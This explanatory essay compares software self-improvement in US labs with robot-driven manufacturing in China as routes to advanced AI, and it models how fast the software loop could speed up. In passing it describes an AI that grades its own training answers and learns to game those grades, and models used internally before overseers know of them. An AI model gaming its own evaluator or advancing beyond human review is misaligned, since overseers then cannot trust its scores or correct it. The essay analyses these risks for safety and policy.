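# Software Self-Improvement and Physical Manufacturing: How National Paths to Advanced AI Differ in Their Safety Failures

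## The two paths and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Some researchers expect it to come from AI systems that improve AI software inside a few laboratories, until the systems hardly need human researchers. Others expect the decisive gains to come from AI that works in factories and robots, learns from that work, and builds more of the machines it operates. Writers usually link the software path with the United States and the manufacturing path with China. The two paths could go wrong in different ways, and different regulators would be able to notice the failures.

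On the software path, engineers in a laboratory set a goal, such as reducing the computing power needed to train a model. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions rather than only answer questions, then write the training code, run experiments and keep the changes that raise the score. The resulting model helps build its successor. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, traces how far the company has moved in this direction. Anthropic's staff wrote all the code themselves until 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and now use agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The company describes agents that build and train models on their own as a possible future stage.

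The manufacturing path has a partial example in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou. The robot maker UBTECH opened a plant there in September 2026 that can make a humanoid robot every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Robots work beside human staff to make other robots, doing the simple work of unstacking, loading and carrying. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026) reports that final assembly relies on robotic arms, power-assisted lifting gear, driverless carts and rotating workbenches. The 10,000 figure is the plant's capacity rather than its output, and UBTECH sold 921 full-size robots in the first half of 2026.

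A fuller version would also send data back. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a car assembly line whose mobile robots switch from building a sports car to building a light truck. The robots record every contact with objects and people, share the recordings with each other and with a central AI "line director", and improve as they work. The study counts this among the things China "has developed or is pursuing", a phrase that doesn't show how much of it is already running.

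### Basic terms

The definition of AGI is part of the dispute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks and leaves forecasts about robotics aside. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed China's Politburo in April 2025, uses the term for machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Zheng's definition excludes a system that can only reason, however well, so it rules out AGI without a body from the start. The cognitive definition leaves open whether AGI needs a body, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

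*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI helps develop more capable AI, which then contributes more. Wen (2026) argues in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that a gain must strengthen the system's capacity to produce later gains, so repeated optimisation alone does not qualify. The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) uses the example of a coding agent in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*. An agent that fixes more bugs has only become better at its job, but if it rewrites its own tools and so makes the next rewrite more efficient, the improvement has begun to be recursive. Wen finds that existing systems do this in limited settings, but that nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

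Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) make a stricter distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers that shares Wen's main title. They use "bounded self-refinement" for systems that improve against a fixed outside test, and "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the test or the process by which they improve. Nearly all the surveyed papers describe the bounded kind. This is somewhat reassuring for safety because humans can audit a fixed test, but the survey covers only what developers publish, and the most advanced work happens inside companies.

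*Embodied AI* senses and acts through a physical machine such as a robot or a vehicle. Hannas and colleagues note that Chinese authors often use the term more broadly to include agents that act in simulated worlds. A Chinese plan to fund "embodied intelligence" may therefore pay for robots or for simulation software that runs in an ordinary data centre.

*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a laboratory finds a training method that needs half as many calculations for the same result, its effective compute doubles without new chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate recent growth by multiplying three yearly factors: about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for software efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten.

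*Doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that grows tenfold a year has a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, and faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Many people mean this faster growth by "intelligence explosion", a phrase the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965. Effective compute measures gains from better algorithms and new chip factories on one scale, but it leaves out robots, mines and power stations, so measuring the manufacturing path also requires doubling times for physical things.

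A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a system or its oversight goes wrong, with a cause, a course and an effect. For example, a model that grades its own training answers learns to produce whatever gets high grades, so its scores rise but its ability does not. Chen and colleagues report this pattern in published self-improvement systems. A factory counterpart would be a robot that learns a bad grip from one odd batch of parts and passes it to every other robot on the network.

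### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) breaks AI development into three feedback loops. In each loop, better AI improves one input to AI development, which in turn produces better AI. The loops differ in which work AI takes over and how long that work takes to improve AI.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay |
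|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers: algorithms, data, training methods | Training a new leading model: about three months |
| Chip technology | Research and design at semiconductor firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of factories yields better chips | Bringing new technology into the factories and printing a stock of new chips: many months |
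| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Building new factories: years |

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the order shown in the table. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI developers can record their own staff at work and generate the training data they need. The software loop's short delay is another reason to start there. Chip research is also mostly desk work, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not build AI, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

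Because an earlier loop keeps running when a later one starts, Forethought distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone, one driven by software and chip technology together, and a "full-stack" explosion driven by all three loops. The software explosion could come most suddenly and the full-stack explosion least suddenly. Whether any of them would accelerate depends on how much extra output each doubling of effort produces.

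The delays are less precise than the table suggests. Refining a model after its main training takes far less than three months. A factory can often produce a new NVIDIA design with little wait, whereas a new ASML machine has to be built and installed first. AI might also shorten the delays as it improves, and the authors call the choice of three loops "somewhat arbitrary". The order is a forecast based on reasoning rather than measurement, although events since March 2025 fit its first step. Chen and colleagues note that by May 2026, Claude reportedly wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

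The software path is Forethought's software loop, which runs with little or no new hardware. The manufacturing path starts with chip production and expands to robots, other machines and power supply. Chip technology falls between the two because AI can do most of the thinking without a factory, but a factory still has to make the chips.

Forethought's scheme leaves almost no role for AI learning from robots' work. It includes data from physical experiments only as a slow part of the software loop, and the authors think this data drives less progress than training and refining new models. Many Chinese scientists hold the opposite view. The disagreement is easy to miss because people use "the manufacturing path" for two independent claims.

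### The learning claim and the growth claim

The *learning claim* is that general intelligence needs, or is best reached through, acting in the physical world. On this argument, language models learn from descriptions. They infer a word's meaning from its relations to other words, and whatever people never wrote down, such as how a wet glass slips in the hand, is missing or thin. A machine that acts can observe the results and correct itself. In an interview that Qian quotes, Zhang Peng, who heads the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes the sequence as building a brain, giving it hands and feet, returning the results of its actions as a learning signal, and modifying the model. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, adds that a fixed stock of data can never exceed what humans have already expressed.

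Supporters of embodied intelligence differ on how essential it is to AI. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls it "the only way" to sustain AI's development. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, considers it crucial for understanding the physical world but expects large models to remain the foundation.

The strong version has become hard to defend for purely intellectual work. The feats of current AI that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and the transfer of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI did both without a body, but these examples don't challenge the weaker version, that skill in the physical world needs physical experience. Although Hannas and colleagues take the Chinese programme seriously, they warn that embodiment will not automatically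 lead to AGI and that the research may simply produce more useful robots.

The *growth claim* is that once AI can direct physical work, automated industry can multiply itself quickly. This claim doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. Forethought reasons that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots if raw materials hold out, and that output more than doubles if the robots also improve robot technology. The idea is older than today's AI. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a factory that can make and assemble all of its own parts.

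Advanced automation does not require humanoid robots. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* calls factories full of humanoids building more humanoids a naive picture of it. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a sequence in which the expansion begins with AI directing human workers, followed later by machines that reproduce without people.

Either claim could be true without the other. AI might learn a great deal from robots while factories expand at an ordinary pace, limited by ore, electricity and building permits. Or a model trained entirely in a data centre might direct an industrial boom in which robots supply labour but do nothing to improve the AI. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance, a question that makes sense only if the two claims are separate.

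The learning and growth claims also call for different evidence. To test the learning claim, researchers could train similar models with and without large amounts of robot experience and compare them on unfamiliar tasks, including non-physical ones. Testing the growth claim means measuring what share of a robot's parts and assembly robots can supply, how long a robot must work to replace the labour that went into it, and whether materials and power keep up. The evidence from Liuzhou concerns the growth claim, and so far it shows robots doing a small share of the work.

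The two claims also imply different risks. If the learning claim is right, AI will acquire important abilities while it is already moving among people and equipment, outside the laboratories where developers test new models. If the growth claim is right, the danger lies more in scale, because whoever directs the machines could gain industrial and military capacity faster than anyone else could respond. A fault in the system that directs the machines would also affect how all of that capacity is used.

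### Paths, countries and the questions to ask of both

A country can follow both paths. The German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World* judges that the United States leads on language models and China is ahead in building the base for physical AI, and it expects an advantage for whichever side combines the two. Chinese laboratories also work on software self-improvement, often without using the term. Qian cites the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute, which says its system discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. In Japan, the company Sakana AI has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. Investment in robots does not prove a belief in the learning claim. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, lists growth and economic and military power among the benefits Chinese policymakers see in embodied AI, and AGI only as a possible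 one. The United States and China are the main cases because most of the literature concerns them.

Forethought compares its loops on speed, how far each could go and who would hold power. It does not compare the accidents each might cause or the oversight each would face, and few other writers do. Four questions make it possible to compare the loops on safety, and the way the loops work suggests provisional answers.

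The two paths differ in speed. A three-month software cycle leaves a regulator much less time than a factory that takes years to build. They also differ in visibility. A developer can use a new model inside its own organisation (*internal use*) before anyone outside has heard of it. A chip factory under construction is visible to neighbours and in satellite images, though the software that will run it is not.

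The two paths also differ in who is harmed first and who can stop the process. A robot's mistake can injure the worker next to it within seconds, whereas a hidden flaw in a model may do its damage much later, after the model has helped to train its successors. A single company can halt its own training run if it notices the problem and is willing to fall behind competitors. Halting an industrial expansion would take the agreement of many owners of mines, power stations and factories, or a government able to compel them.

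## Why countries lean towards one path or the other

The United States and China pursue both paths, but American developers have a much larger supply of advanced chips, while China has far more factories and industrial robots. Economists who study *national innovation systems* try to explain why such differences last for decades and how they influence what a country's engineers attempt next.

### National innovation systems

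Three books established the innovation systems approach, which studies a country's whole network of firms, universities, state bodies and rules. Christopher Freeman (1987) studied how Japan had caught up with Western industry, and credited the way its ministries, companies, schools and suppliers worked together. Bengt-Åke Lundvall (1992) concentrated on what the makers and users of a technology learn from each other. Richard Nelson (1993) edited a comparison of fifteen countries. A researcher using this approach to study a robot maker would ask not only whether it employs good engineers, but also who trained them, who financed the firm, who bought its first clumsy machines, and whether those buyers' complaints reached the designers.

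The approach assumes that useful knowledge is hard to move. *From Economics of Knowledge to Learning Economy*, a chapter in a later collection of Lundvall's work, sorts knowledge into know-what (facts), know-why (scientific explanations), know-how (skill) and know-who (knowing who can help and having their trust). Databases can hold facts and journals can publish explanations, but know-how tends to stay with the person or team that has it. A firm that lacks it usually has to hire the experts or merge with their company.

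National systems matter because much knowledge is hard to transfer between countries, so they can't always copy the best method in use elsewhere. The approach therefore predicts that countries will build new technologies on the industries they already have. Applied to AI, it suggests that a country with strong software firms will use AI first to improve software, and that a country with dense manufacturing will use it in factories. It doesn't predict how strongly a country will favour one path, or which path leads to AGI.

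### Learning from science and learning from practice

*Forms of Knowledge and Modes of Innovation* (Jensen, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two modes of innovation. Firms in the science mode (STI, for science, technology and innovation) spend on research, work with universities and rely on codified knowledge, which is written down in a form others can use. Firms in the practice mode (DUI, for doing, using and interacting) learn from making things and from their customers and staff. Kenneth Arrow's classic example, from 1962, is that factories became more efficient at building aeroplane frames as they built more of them.

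The researchers tested the distinction on 692 Danish firms, using a survey about the years around 2000. They coded each firm on ten yes-or-no traits. Seven belong to the practice mode, including teams drawn from several professions, systems for collecting employees' proposals, and close cooperation with customers. The three science-mode traits are spending on research, cooperating with researchers, and employing people with scientific training. The researchers sorted the firms into four groups using latent class analysis, which groups cases by their pattern of answers. They then used logistic regression to compare each group's odds of having brought a new product or service to market in the previous three years with those of the group that had few traits of either mode.

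| Group of firms | Share of firms | Odds ratio | Odds ratio with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few traits of either mode | 41% | 1 (baseline) | 1 (baseline) |
| Science mode | 11% | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Practice mode | 30% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Both modes | 19% | 7.8 | 5.1 |

Once the model controls for industry, size, ownership and whether a firm makes standard or customised products, science-mode firms have almost no lead over practice-mode firms. Much of their apparent advantage came from being concentrated in high-tech manufacturing, where new products are common anyway. Firms that combine the two modes keep a large lead.

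An odds ratio of 5.1 can correspond to a much smaller increase in probability. Suppose a quarter of the baseline firms had launched something new, which makes their odds one to three. Multiplying those odds by 5.1 gives a probability of about 63%, or two and a half times the baseline. The result is also a correlation, and the regression doesn't control for profits, so a successful firm may have had the money both to hire scientists and to reorganise its teams. The finding may not hold for countries either, because a country can be strong in both modes without its scientists and factory engineers working together. Still, it lends some support, by analogy, to the German Marshall Fund's expectation that the side that combines language models with physical AI will gain an advantage.

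The two modes correspond only loosely to the two paths. *From Economics of Knowledge to Learning Economy* describes Keith Pavitt's 1984 classification of 2,000 British innovations, which puts software among the "specialised suppliers", firms that often develop products together with customers. AI developers work this way too. Their staff use their own coding agents every day, see where the agents fail, and change them. According to the chapter, engineers in fiercely competitive fields often have a working solution before science can explain it, which describes neural networks well. Both paths therefore depend heavily on practice, which moves faster on the software path because it happens on computers.

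### What the American system supplies

Venture capital funds expect most of their investments to fail, which suits laboratories that spend heavily for years before earning a profit. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already ran very large cloud-computing businesses when language models took off, so laboratories could rent computing power they could not have built alone. California's courts do not enforce most agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor, and engineers carry know-how from one laboratory to the next.

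The plans of American laboratory heads fit these conditions. Qian cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that the software loop would speed up AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who aims to have AI that builds its own successor by 2028. These plans need a great deal of computing power, because AI researchers working around the clock will propose more experiments than any laboratory can run.

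The difference in computing power is large, and satellite images give some idea of its size. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used this to estimate the power of the computers inside. Estimates of Huawei's chip sales suggested which chips the buildings held. They estimated that the site had computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range would be about an eighth.

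Horinger is only one site, but it is among China's biggest. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

American export controls, rather than shortages of land or electricity, hold Huawei back by limiting its access to advanced chipmaking. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling in high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to receive data quickly enough, would not close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. By then,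 the weaker performance of each Huawei chip will be a growing part of the problem. Huawei's long-term plan is to stack circuits vertically, and the first AI chip built that way is due in 2030.

### What the Chinese system supplies

China leads in factory robots by about as wide a margin as the United States leads in chips. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts 354,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2025, 59% of the world total and more than nine times the American figure.

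| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Approximate number per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 250 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 110 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 290 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 580 |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% | 300 |

South Korea installed more than twice as many robots per person as China, while Japan and Germany installed slightly more per person than China. China leads in total installations, which matters for the growth claim because a bigger market supports more suppliers, repair firms and engineers. The United States is behind China on both measures.

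However, the robot count is weak evidence about AI. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement, and they don't necessarily send back data that could train a model. They are also concentrated in a few industries. Based on figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries accounted for 254,000, or 72%, of the robots installed in China in 2025.

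The rise of Chinese robot makers is more directly relevant to know-how. They supplied 30% of the robots installed in China in 2020 and 57% in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). In the metal and machinery industry, their share reached 85%. A robot maker with nearby motor suppliers and factory customers can learn in the practice mode, by changing a part, watching it work and changing it again. But foreign suppliers grew faster than domestic ones in China in 2025, and the domestic share fell to 55%.

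China's provinces and cities have long tried out policies that the central government later copies or drops. Qian reports that some have funded boot camps that produce training data by having hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, sometimes controlled remotely by people and sometimes on their own. An American start-up would normally have to pay for such data itself. Public money makes the data easier to gather, but doesn't ensure that anyone can use the data to train a better robot.

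Beijing's own timetable for AI in robotics is fairly slow. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, directs AI research towards physical uses. According to the International Federation of Robotics, under the plan humanoid robots should become commercial products only towards the end of that period, and AI should become widespread in conventional industrial robots over the next five to ten years.

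### Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan

A strong robot industry evidently does not commit a country to the manufacturing path. Japan, Freeman's original example of a successful innovation system, still has some of the leading makers of industrial robots. But the International Federation of Robotics expects no major recovery in Japanese demand for robots soon, and Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has a laboratory for recursive self-improvement that works on software.

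South Korea has strengths suited to both paths. It uses robots intensively, and its firms SK Hynix and Samsung make the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei lacks. German industry is known for skilled workers and long relationships between machine makers and their customers, which are practice-mode strengths, but robot sales there are falling and the car industry's share of them is shrinking. Taiwan's importance comes mainly from TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's leading processors. Governments have offered billions to reproduce TSMC's factories elsewhere, but the most advanced production has remained concentrated in Taiwan, which shows how hard it can be to move know-how.

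### Chinese thinking on AGI and the shortage of chips

Qian argues that many Chinese scientists and company heads have come to share a closed-loop view of AGI like that of Zhang Peng at Z.ai, in which the results of a machine's actions go back into training. The model learns from images and sound as well as text, and to predict how the world will respond, before it acts. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects AI to interact first with people through language, then with virtual worlds through agents, and finally with the physical world through robots. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts physical interaction last. Zhu Song-chun of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence wants machines to learn their values from human examples by living and working among people.

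Qian connects this view to scarce computing power. If automated coding were the main route to AGI, the chip shortage would be China's central problem. If AGI depends on physical experience, China's factories become an advantage, and the longer timetable gives its chip industry time to improve. Qian suggests that the shortage, the government's interest in practical uses and the scientists' sincere belief probably developed together, and doesn't accuse the scientists of rationalising. The same reasoning applies to the United States, where a software-based theory of AGI is convenient because chips are plentiful and manufacturing is weaker.

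The chip shortage cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang Bo pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s, and the country's national robotics strategy is about ten years old, so both predate the American chip controls of October 2022. Firms that are short of chips also don't all draw the same conclusion. DeepSeek has bet on mathematics and coding, language, and multimodal models, and Qian finds no clear interest in embodiment there. Robots still require computing power, because developers have to train their models on large amounts of video and sensor data. Scarcity probably explains the spread of the closed-loop view better than its origin.

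It is also unclear how far the government shares this view. The Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths to AGI and lists embodied AI among the technologies to encourage, but its executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thinks bringing AI to everyone is more important than chasing AGI, and Huawei's founder Ren Zhengfei holds a similar view. Officials who pay for robots may mainly worry about a shrinking workforce. Qian's evidence consists largely of public statements by people who want funding, investors or official approval. Such statements are better evidence of what sounds persuasive in China than of where laboratories spend their money.

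### Evidence against a clean split

Chinese developers are also automating their own software work. Qian reports that MiniMax, a company its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. That is close to the share reported for Anthropic three months later. The figures may not be comparable, since companies can count differently, and writing most of the code is not the same as doing most of the research.

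The Shanghai Innovation Institute went further with a system that searches for new neural-network designs and also records how AI agents use tools in real tasks, then uses those records to train the next model. The institute calls this a "self-evolving closed loop". It involves no robots and comes close to what American laboratories mean by recursive self-improvement. Z.ai and Moonshot are also investing heavily in coding agents. Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown treat embodiment as one of several routes to AGI that Chinese institutions are exploring, alongside large models and brain-inspired research.

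On the American side, Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Google DeepMind trains models that control robots, and the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence works on a general-purpose model for many kinds of machine. Google DeepMind and World Labs also build world models, which are prominent in Chinese accounts of AGI. In 2025 the United States overtook Japan to become the second-largest market for industrial robots.

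Both countries therefore pursue both paths, but in different proportions. If one path stalled, each country could turn to firms already working on the other. Shifting towards manufacturing would still be slow, because an American company can write robot software quickly but can't quickly assemble thousands of parts suppliers. A Chinese laboratory can adopt a published training method within weeks, though it may lack the chips to use it at full scale.

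### How well the theory stands up

Theories of why countries differ can too easily be made to fit whatever countries do, but Peter Hall and David Soskice made a bolder and more testable claim in *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001). They divided rich democracies into liberal market economies, such as the United States and Britain, and coordinated market economies, such as Germany and Japan. Firms in liberal economies can hire and fire quickly and raise money from investors who tolerate risk, so they should be better at radical innovation. Firms in coordinated economies should be better at steady improvement because they have long-term employees, vocational training and patient lenders. Hall and Soskice supported the claim with patent data comparing the United States with Germany in 1983–84 and 1993–94.

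Taylor (2004), in *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation*, tested the theory on all the countries it covers, using data from several decades. Taylor counted patents and scholarly publications and also weighted them by citations, reasoning that radical inventions are cited more often. Few of the data showed the predicted pattern, and the evidence for the theory depended heavily on one outlier, the United States. Taylor found little reason to think that liberal economies as a group innovate more radically.

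This weakens any argument that American institutions lead to software breakthroughs because they are liberal. The United States may still be unusual for other reasons, such as the size of its market, its military research or the foreign scientists it attracts. Taylor's measures, patents and papers, also miss a great deal of the steady improvement on factory floors, because they record codified knowledge. Jensen, Johnson and colleagues made a similar complaint about the European innovation scoreboard, which had indicators for the science mode but none for the practice mode. Neither side of this dispute tested China, because Hall and Soskice's theory covers industrialised democracies.

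Firms can also work around their national system. German biotechnology companies have hired specialists and raised money on international markets when domestic institutions didn't suit them. A Chinese laboratory that rents computing power abroad and an American robot maker that buys its motors in Shenzhen are doing something similar.

Jeffrey Ding disputes the emphasis on invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the countries which gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, throughout their economies, and that they needed many competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones. This theory does not necessarily predict Chinese success, because Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. The evidence from robots is mixed, since China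 installs far more of them than any other country, but nearly three-quarters go to three groups of industries.

Ding's argument applies best while AI remains a tool that many firms have to learn to use. If the software loop became fast enough, a laboratory with a short lead might pull far ahead before others could adopt its earlier models, and invention would matter more than it did with electricity.

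These studies measure innovation or economic power, and bear on safety only indirectly. The Danish regression does not distinguish firms that launched dangerous products from firms that launched safe ones, and Taylor's patent counts have the same limitation. Still, the distinction between codified knowledge and know-how plausibly affects oversight. A laboratory can give an inspector its test results and training records, if the law requires it or the laboratory agrees. In a factory, technicians hold some of the knowledge of what goes wrong, such as which robot to watch on a humid day, and an inspector who reads only the manual will miss it. AI laboratories also have some unwritten knowledge, such as engineers' sense of when a training run looks odd. As AI agents take over more of that work, fewer people will have this knowledge.

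## How the software loop works and how fast it could run

In each turn of the software loop, people or AI systems propose changes, such as a new way to filter training data, then code them and test them in experiments. The changes they select go into the next model. The loop's speed depends on how much of this work people still do and on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

### One turn of the loop

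Proposing a change requires knowing what others have tried and judging which problems matter. AI systems have plenty of this knowledge, but Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement research identifies choosing a research direction as the bottleneck that keeps humans involved. In a recent test that supports this finding, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

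Writing the code is the most automated step, and people mostly steer and review. Developers can train models on coding by trial and error because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

Experiments need computing power and time. A laboratory can't afford to test every idea at full size, so it tries most of them on small models and guesses what will happen on large ones. The guess often fails. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that work at small scale and disappoint at large scale. OpenAI spent about a third as much on computing for research as on computing for training in 2024, according to a press report that Whitfill and Wu (2025) use in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

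Selecting results requires an evaluator, meaning anything that scores a change as better or worse. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from programs that check formal proofs down to a model's opinion of its own work. Published systems improve themselves most where the evaluator is reliable, as in mathematics and coding. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. In most of the surveyed systems, a machine produces the score, and people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy.

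Training the successor takes about three months and a large share of the laboratory's chips, so people still decide when to start it. The new model then replaces the agents that helped build it, and the next cycle begins with more capable agents doing the research.

A single turn of the loop may improve the software only slightly. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. Doubling the software's efficiency would take about 69 successive gains of that size. The loop accelerates if the next 69 take less time to find than the first 69 did.

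### When progress speeds up

Economists already had a model for this question. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* adapts an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces economic growth. Let A be software efficiency and E the amount of research effort. If twice the effort always gives twice the speed, then

growth rate of A = k × E ÷ A^(1/r)

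where k is a constant. Dividing by A^(1/r) represents ideas becoming harder to find as software improves. The returns to research, r, measure how mild that effect is: when cumulative research effort doubles once, efficiency doubles r times.

As long as humans do the research, E grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI does all of it and the stock of chips stays fixed, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. A's growth rate is then proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), and each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get shorter if r is above 1, but if r is below 1 they get longer even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

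The table shows ten doublings, which make the software 1,024 times as efficient, when the first takes three months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1.1 months | 19 months |
| 1 | the same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 14 months | 74 months |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 27.5 months, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency at 27.5 months. No real software can be infinitely efficient, so a usable model needs a ceiling on efficiency.

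The example also overstates the benefit of parallel work, because a thousand researchers working at once will duplicate some of each other's work and wait for each other's results. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that doubling the parallel labour raises the pace of progress by only about 23%. Under that assumption, ten doublings take about 26 months at r = 1.2 and 38 months at r = 0.8. The threshold is still r = 1, but being slightly above or below it makes much less difference over the first few years.

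### Where the estimate of 1.2 comes from

Forethought gives a median estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It began with Epoch AI's figure for image-recognition software and made five adjustments.

| Step | Reason | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Efficiency of training image-recognition models doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Capability | More efficient training also makes models smarter, which the authors count as worth a second doubling | 2.8 |
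| Later refinement | Fine-tuning and better tools add gains after the main training | 4 |
| Fixed compute for experiments | Researchers could no longer run more experiments each year | 3 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | Researchers could no longer pick the easy gains that each larger generation of hardware opens up | 1.7 |
| Worsening returns | Software will be closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are close to guesses. The capability adjustment, for example, lies between two estimates, a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The final median is just above the threshold, so a modest change to any one step would move it below.

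The starting point is also open to dispute. Epoch AI derived the image-recognition figure from a single average growth rate, using the number of publishing authors as a proxy for research effort. It had much better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record every test and every gain in playing strength. Epoch AI estimated r for Stockfish at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and gave that result more weight than the others. Applying Forethought's adjustments to 0.83 in the same way gives about 0.7. The adjustments suit a chess program less well, since Forethought designed them for training efficiency. Even so, the choice of starting point determines whether the median falls above or below the threshold. Both figures are high compared with those for other research, such as the estimate of about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole.

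To turn r into a forecast, Forethought imagines AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. It estimates that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. It also guesses that software could improve by a factor of a million to ten million billion before reaching its limits, and it lowers r as software approaches those limits.

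Thousands of simulated combinations of these values give roughly a 60% chance that software alone would compress three or more years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten or more. At the median values, progress speeds up for a while and then slows. The scenario includes no pauses for people to understand what the AI has done or check that it is safe, so a laboratory that paused for this would move more slowly than the forecast.

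The initial speed-up is hard to estimate. One source for the estimate is a survey of five researchers, whose answers ranged from 2 to 20 times for AI progress as a whole. METR (2026) objected to a survey that Anthropic had used for a related purpose, citing its small sample, its framing and earlier evidence that people judge such speed-ups poorly. The same objections apply to the survey of five researchers.

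### The compute objection

The most serious objection to the forecast is that AI research depends on experiments, which thinking can't replace. Once a laboratory's chips are all in use, a million extra researchers can do little except discuss which experiments to run next.

Economists express this with a production function, a formula that gives output for any mix of inputs. In a common version, the pace of research F depends on computing power C and thinking L:

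F = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

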